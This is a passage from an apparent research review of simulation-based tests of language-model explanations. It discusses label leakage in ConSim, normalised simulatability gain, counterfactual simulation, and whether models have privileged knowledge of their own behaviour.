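Work on how language models learn from examples supports the idea that prior knowledge dominates in models of this size. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) measured how much examples in the prompt change the answers of models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. After eight correctly labelled examples, a version of Llama-3.1-8B kept its original answer for 81.5 per cent of IMDB reviews and 70 per cent of AG News articles. Those original answers were mostly right, so there was often no reason to change them. When the labels were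 swapped in all eight examples, the model followed the swapped labels on about 52 per cent of the reviews, which is no better than chance. ConSim's film-review examples, about half of them mislabelled, give a simulator even less reason to change its answers.

### Would larger simulators do better?

All four simulators have at most 15 billion parameters, and the researchers ran them without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers list both as limitations, along with the choice of datasets, which were almost certainly in the simulators' training data.

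The simulators' size could matter. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models on examples with swapped labels and found that small models kept to the labels' usual meanings while the largest followed the examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found a similar difference at much smaller sizes in models that process images. Examples raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15.1 points on pictures that contradict what it had learned to expect, and lowered it by 1.6 points on ordinary ones. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less specific to the surprising pictures. The replication's simulators are therefore in a size range where one would expect them to rely heavily on prior knowledge.

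However, stronger models have not always benefited from concepts either. In the original study by Poché and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gained practically nothing from concepts when given the real class names. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Descriptions of active autoencoder concepts did not improve any model's predictions, and they made Gemini's worse. The descriptions did change some answers, so the predictors were not just ignoring them. The task has no fixed classes, so it does not test the shortcut hypothesis, but the result gives little reason to expect that ConSim's small gains would become large with a more capable simulator.

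### A baseline that only names the classes

ConSim anonymised the classes to counter task-solving, but this lets an explanation help by showing what each label means. To measure how much this alone helps, Poché and colleagues built a baseline called classes-as-concepts, which has one concept for each class, described by the class's name. It explains the answer "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon" when the class names are real, and links Class_0 to "surgeon" when they are anonymised.

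This explanation contains nothing about how the classifier reaches its answers, so it is useless when the classes keep their real names. Its average score with Qwen in that setting differed by only 0.2 points from the score with no explanation. When the classes were anonymised, it scored highest, beating the no-explanation baseline by 13.8 points and the best real method, the autoencoder, by 2.2 points. Its lead over every other method was significant.

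These figures also give a rough estimate of how much of a real method's gain comes from leakage. With anonymised classes, the autoencoder beats no explanation by 13.8 − 2.2 = 11.6 points. With real names, where there is nothing to decode, all methods, including the no-explanation baseline, score within about 2 points of each other. So about 9 or 10 of the 11.6 points disappear when the simulator has the class names from the start. This estimate is inexact because real names also make the texts easier to classify without the explanation. Still, the most natural reading is that the anonymised test mainly measures how well a set of concepts reveals which class each label stands for.

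All of these results come from one simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B. They show that an uninformative explanation *can* win, but a simulator that is better or worse at decoding labels might change how far ahead or behind classes-as-concepts is.

### Why hiding words would not help

Removing the class names from the explanations as well would not solve the problem. If we delete "dentist" and "dentistry" from a concept's top words, "teeth" and "dental" still identify the class. If we delete those too, the concept has no description left. Poché and colleagues make the same point about synonyms. A classifier usually recognises dentists by things related to dentistry, so a true description of what it relies on will also identify the class.

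The leakage-adjusted score of Hase and colleagues does not solve the problem either, because it requires some items without leakage. When a global explanation contains a key to the labels, that key helps with every text in the test.

This bias affects the ranking of real methods. Anonymised prompts reward concepts that merely duplicate the classes, such as one that means "sports news". A reader learns something new about the classifier from a concept of Indian place names that counts towards "dentist", but that concept is a poor clue to what Class_8 means. The same goes for SVD's academic concept. PCA and SVD may therefore rank low partly because it is hard to work out what the anonymised classes mean from their concepts. They may also be bad explanations, and the anonymised scores can't separate these two causes.

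Similar shortcuts exist in other evaluations of language models. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about structural shortcuts in the data used to score automatic labels for neurons and autoencoder concepts. It compares them with older cases, such as tests of how two sentences relate, where a model could often find the answer from only one of the sentences.

### The recommendations

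Poché and colleagues make five recommendations based on their results. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct reply or a replication, but other recent work is relevant to several of the recommendations.

They suggest including a larger share of the classifier's errors than the half used in ConSim. If a share *e* of the texts are errors, a simulator that always gives the true class scores 1 − e. With 80 per cent errors it scores only 0.2, which leaves more room for a good explanation to raise the score. With two classes, however, a simulator that always gives the *wrong* class would then score 0.8, and it could learn to do this from examples that are mostly mislabelled. A sample dominated by errors is also a poor guide to the model's ordinary behaviour. Reporting *r* and *w* separately would avoid both problems, because solving the task gives a high *r* and a low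 *w*, while reversing the labels gives the opposite.

Any study with anonymised classes should include a label-leakage baseline such as classes-as-concepts, which takes almost no work to add. A method that beats this baseline must convey something beyond the meaning of the labels, but one that falls short may still contain useful information about the model and just be less helpful for working out what the labels mean. A stricter control would give the simulator explanations of a *different* classifier for the same task. These would reveal the labels about equally well, so any advantage of the correct explanations would have to come from information specific to the model they explain.

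The recommendation to use novel or difficult tasks addresses the cause of task-solving most directly. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) shows how much this choice of task can matter. Four simulators predicted the decisions of a small model on 55 texts with planted rules. Some rules required two trigger words to appear together, while others required only one of the triggers. Ordinary word attributions did not let the simulators tell these rules apart, so they were nearly always wrong when only one of two required words was present. The researchers then added a sign for each pair of words, showing whether the two together count for more or less than the sum of their separate effects. With these signs, one simulator, Gemma4-31B, went from 44 to 54 correct answers, and another, Nimble-9B, went from 41 to 53.

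Gains of around 20 points are far larger than any the replication found with real class names. They show that simulators can use an explanation when they cannot guess the answer and the explanation contains the missing information. But planted rules are simpler than what a real classifier learns, so a method that describes them well may do worse on natural behaviour. Familiar tasks with confusable classes, like the GoEmotions groups, are a compromise.

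The same experiment supports the advice to use several simulators and report each one separately. The added signs helped Gemma4-8B only slightly and Tev1-4B not at all, so studies that each used only one of the four simulators could have reached opposite conclusions about the same explanation. Poché and colleagues also recommend favouring better language models. This makes sense for testing whether an explanation contains usable information, but less clearly so if the simulator is meant to stand in for human readers. Balog and Bakken found that more capable models were even less like the pupils they were imitating. And when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, which already predicted well without them. An average over simulators would hide this difference.

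More selections of texts make the scores steadier, and the replication's fifty are a clear improvement on five. But with enough data, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, so the recommendation also includes effect sizes. The autoencoder's lead with real class names is statistically significant, but it amounts to one extra correct prediction in 55, and few users would choose a method for that. Using more selections also takes much more computing. The whole project used 590 hours on H100 processors.

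Another remedy, not on the list, is to train the simulator on the explained model's answers, so that it doesn't have to learn how the model behaves from 20 examples. Sun does this for word attributions, training one copy of a simulator on texts with their most important words added and another on the texts alone. Both copies learn to predict the explained model's output instead of the true class. Training on many of the model's answers should make the simulator rely less on prior knowledge, but it brings back the risk that the simulator learns patterns no human reader would notice. Sun also supplies the important words for the test texts, on the grounds that they add no information to the text. That argument is not fully sound, because the choice of words depends on the model's answer and can leak it.

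## Simulation tests on altered inputs

In counterfactual simulation, a simulator sees the explained model's answer to one input and then predicts its answer to an altered version. This gives the simulator more to go on than when it has to predict answers to unrelated new texts, where it can fall back on classifying the texts itself. Most such studies test explanations that language models write about themselves in ordinary sentences, so their scores can't be used to rank methods for finding concepts. But the same designs would work with concept explanations, and the results show where such a test can go wrong.

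### Precision, generality and a missing baseline

GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured how often explanations mislead people in this way. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write related questions from each explanation, ten per explanation for the yes-or-no question set StrategyQA. People then worked out which answer the explanation implied for each related question, and set aside the questions for which it implied none.

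Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model's actual answer matches the implied one. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of those questions. Suppose a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, and we have five related questions. People set one aside, and the model's answers match the implied ones on three of the other four, so precision is 0.75. If each of those four is about whether a different bird can fly, any two share one word ("fly") out of three distinct words, ignoring "can". Their similarity is 0.33, so generality is 0.67.

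Precision was about 80 per cent, and it was unrelated to how convincing people found the explanations. The measure does detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent when Chen and colleagues made the model justify the answer it had rejected. But 80 per cent is hard to interpret without a no-explanation baseline. Each explanation also produces its own test questions, so two methods would be tested on different questions.

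*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark with scenarios on twelve safety-related topics. It used a language model as the simulator and tested four kinds of explanation, including rationales and two attribution methods. Averaged over all topics, none of the four did better than no explanation.

### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got better results with 18 newer models. Their measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), compares the simulator's accuracy with the explanation, A₁, to its accuracy without it, A₀:

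NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The numerator is the plain gain and the denominator is the largest gain possible. For GPT-5 nano, explanations raised the simulators' accuracy from 69.48 to 79.49 per cent, which is 10.01 of a possible 30.52 points and an NSG of 0.33. For GPT-5 mini, accuracy rose from 72.38 to 81.84 per cent, which is 9.46 of a possible 27.62 points and an NSG of 0.34. GPT-5 mini has the smaller plain gain only because the simulators predicted it better without explanations and had fewer errors left to correct.

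Dividing by the remaining errors makes NSG unreliable when few remain. If the baseline is 98 per cent, one extra point of accuracy, which chance alone could produce, gives an NSG of 0.5. The formula also assumes that perfect prediction is possible. Qwen3-32B sometimes changes its answer when asked the same question again, so even a simulator that always guessed the model's most frequent answer would reach an NSG of only 0.78, compared with the 0.36 actually measured.

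Mayne and colleagues took most of their inputs from existing tables of records about patients, employees and bank customers, and turned each record into a short description. For the altered input, they used another record from the same table that differed in at most two features. This avoids impossible cases. An earlier method that edits one feature at a time had produced a record of a woman in her thirties whose menopause came after 40. The simulator receives the original description, the model's answer and the new description, with or without the model's explanation.

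Averaged over five simulators, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points for every explained model, which corresponds to an NSG of 0.11 to 0.37. The benefit depended heavily on the task. NSG was 0.43 for predicting diabetes but 0.06 for dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, the two models tested had NSGs of 0.09 and 0.03.

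### How much of the gain is self-knowledge

A model's explanation might help predict the model's answers on altered inputs because it draws on information the model has about itself, or because any sensible explanation of the answer would help. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer.

| Explained models | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another family's |
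|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |

The models' own explanations were significantly better than another model's in every family, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. However, the advantage is small. Another model's explanation gave 88 to 95 per cent of the same benefit, so most of the benefit does not require any knowledge of the model being explained.

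Explanations may help partly by making simulators more cautious about predicting a change. When the model's answer stayed the same, simulators wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases without explanations and in 12 to 20 per cent with them. An explanation that argues for the original answer may encourage the simulator to predict that answer again, even if the stated reasons have nothing to do with how the model decided.

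### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues reached the opposite result in August 2026. They took prompts mostly from real conversations with chatbots, had a language model pick out unexpected behaviour in the responses, and had an agent edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function returns in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

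The simulator reads the conversation and a proposed edit, and judges whether the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15, so that the correct answers were clear.

When Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B were asked to explain their own behaviour, their explanations did not help any of five simulators, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Both models were then trained on the findings of earlier investigations. Their new explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they contained specific predictions that were often wrong.

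Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged self-knowledge by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how input edits would affect their own outputs and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This result gives no support to the idea that models have privileged self-knowledge, though it doesn't directly contradict the swap test, which compared written explanations from models without this training.

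The experiment with autoencoder concepts is the closest of these tests to a concept explanation, and it also found no benefit. The simulator could look up the 15 most active concepts, with their labels, for up to 32 words or word pieces at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.812 with these lookups and 0.814 without them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lookups changed about a tenth of its answers, mostly from saying that an edit mattered to saying that it didn't. This shift improved its answers on edits that had no effect but made them worse on edits that did.

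The labels gave the simulator the active concepts and their descriptions, but no weights to show how each concept affects the output. The result is therefore evidence against using lists of active concepts as explanations, but it doesn't show whether weighted concepts like those in *ConSim* would help.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of explained models doesn't account for the different results, because both studies include Qwen3-8B. Its explanations had an NSG of 0.29 in the first study and gave no benefit in the second. Mayne and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason before answering, but they also found gains for the Gemma models, which don't reason first.

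Stronger simulators explain at most part of the difference. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the two strongest simulators gained about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 to 12. Normalising narrows this gap but doesn't close it, with an NSG of about 0.23 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.34 for Qwen3-32B, though the stronger simulators worked on a smaller sample. But in the second study, the untrained models' explanations did not help even the weakest simulator.

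Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters, which seems more likely. A patient's record has about ten features, of which at most two change, so an explanation that lists the important features will usually cover the change. Someone can edit a long conversation in many more ways, and the explanation may not mention the part they edit.

The second study also selected behaviour that was hard to explain. In many of its cases, the model made a mistake, and a model that treats its description of a function as correct is unlikely to attribute an error to the parameter names. Even the edits that had no effect were ones the investigating agent had picked as worth testing.

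The baselines also differ. Mayne's simulators saw only the model's answer, such as "yes" for heart disease, while Karvonen's saw the whole response, which may already contain much of what an explanation would add. Repeating the experiment on patient records with the full response in the baseline would test this. If the gain disappeared, the information that the explanations supplied was already in the response.

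### Do language models predict like people?

Most of these results depend on language models as simulators. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues' 2024 replication of a user study suggested that these models can often stand in for people. Chen's team found similar evidence, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.50). When the task was to choose the better of two replies, agreement was 0.30 between GPT-4 and people and 0.27 between people, neither of which is high.

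In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) report less agreement. They asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered StrategyQA questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61 to about 63 per cent, or roughly 15 more correct answers out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

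Language models appeared to benefit far more than people, with average gains of about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people had to answer every question. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 44 per cent of the questions without explanations and 77 per cent with them. Its accuracy over all questions rose from 36 to 66 per cent, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 81 to 85 per cent. If it had guessed the rest at random, its overall gain would have been about 14 points instead of 30.

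GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as people about 60 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 57 per cent. With only two possible answers, that is not much better than chance. The studies' results may differ because Chen's annotators passed an exam and followed strict rules about what an explanation implies, while Hong and Roth's participants guessed what GPT-4 would answer. People and language models could agree about what an explanation means and still expect different answers from the model.

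The choice of alterations also had a large effect. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1, the simulator, by 1 point on questions with added background facts and by 23 points on questions where a word such as "all" had been changed to "some". A comparison of explanation methods therefore has to use the same altered inputs for every method.

### Attributions against rationales

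In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the same two researchers compared word and sentence attributions with explanations that models wrote about themselves. The explained models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the altered input was another question about the same passage. GPT-5 mini was the simulator. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of answers the simulator predicted exactly.

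| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

These gains are hard to interpret because the simulator's prompt leaves out the passage, so an explanation that quotes the passage gives the simulator facts that only the explained model had. For Llama, even a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points. The most important sentence added about 12 more, but it may also be more likely than a random one to contain the answer to the second question. Llama's reasoning improved predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, so it probably helped mostly by providing information about the passage, not about Llama.

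The simulator also affected the size of the gains. With DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5 mini, the most important sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama, although step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9. One word can hardly make up for a missing passage, so the poor result for single words is not a good reason to avoid describing concepts by their top words. The comparison would be fairer if the simulator always had the full text.

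### What a concept explanation would need

To predict the effect of an alteration, the simulator needs weights that show what happens when a concept appears or disappears. *ConSim* uses gradient times input as its local weights, which cover only disappearance. In the earlier example with two neurons, the score for "dentist" was 1.0 × dental − 0.5 × legal, and an ordinary dentist's biography with activations (2, 0) had local weights of 2.0 for dental and 0 for legal. Removing the dental vocabulary lowers the score by 2.0, which is exactly the dental weight. Adding an appearance in court changes the activations to (2, 1) and lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.5, but the legal weight of 0 does not predict this drop. The gradient alone, which is −0.5 for the legal concept, would predict it, and a global explanation could too.

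CEBaB already contains suitable altered texts. A simulator could see a restaurant review, the classifier's rating and a concept explanation, then predict the classifier's rating of a version in which an editor changed what the review says about the service. Researchers would not have to match the discovered concepts to "service" beforehand, because the simulator would do that from the concepts' top words. If those words are too obscure, the method would get a lower score, which is appropriate for a test of the whole explanation. LIBERTy's pairs would also work if researchers accept that related concepts change too.

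Many edits leave the predicted class unchanged, so a simulator could score well by always repeating the original prediction. The test should include enough edits that change the class, and report accuracy on them separately from accuracy on edits that don't. The simulator could also predict whether the score for a class goes up or down. In the biography example, replacing "Bangalore" with "Boston" might lower the score for "dentist" without changing the predicted class. Few simulators would predict that drop unless the explanation included the concept of Indian names and places.

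The swap test would also work for concepts. Like the control suggested earlier for *ConSim*, it would use a different classifier's explanations, but that classifier should also have given the same answer to the original text. Such a test needs a lot of data. In Mayne's study, the advantage of a model's own explanation is only about one percentage point of accuracy. If two explanations led to different results on a tenth of the pairs, it would take about 4,000 pairs for a one-point difference to reach twice its standard error.
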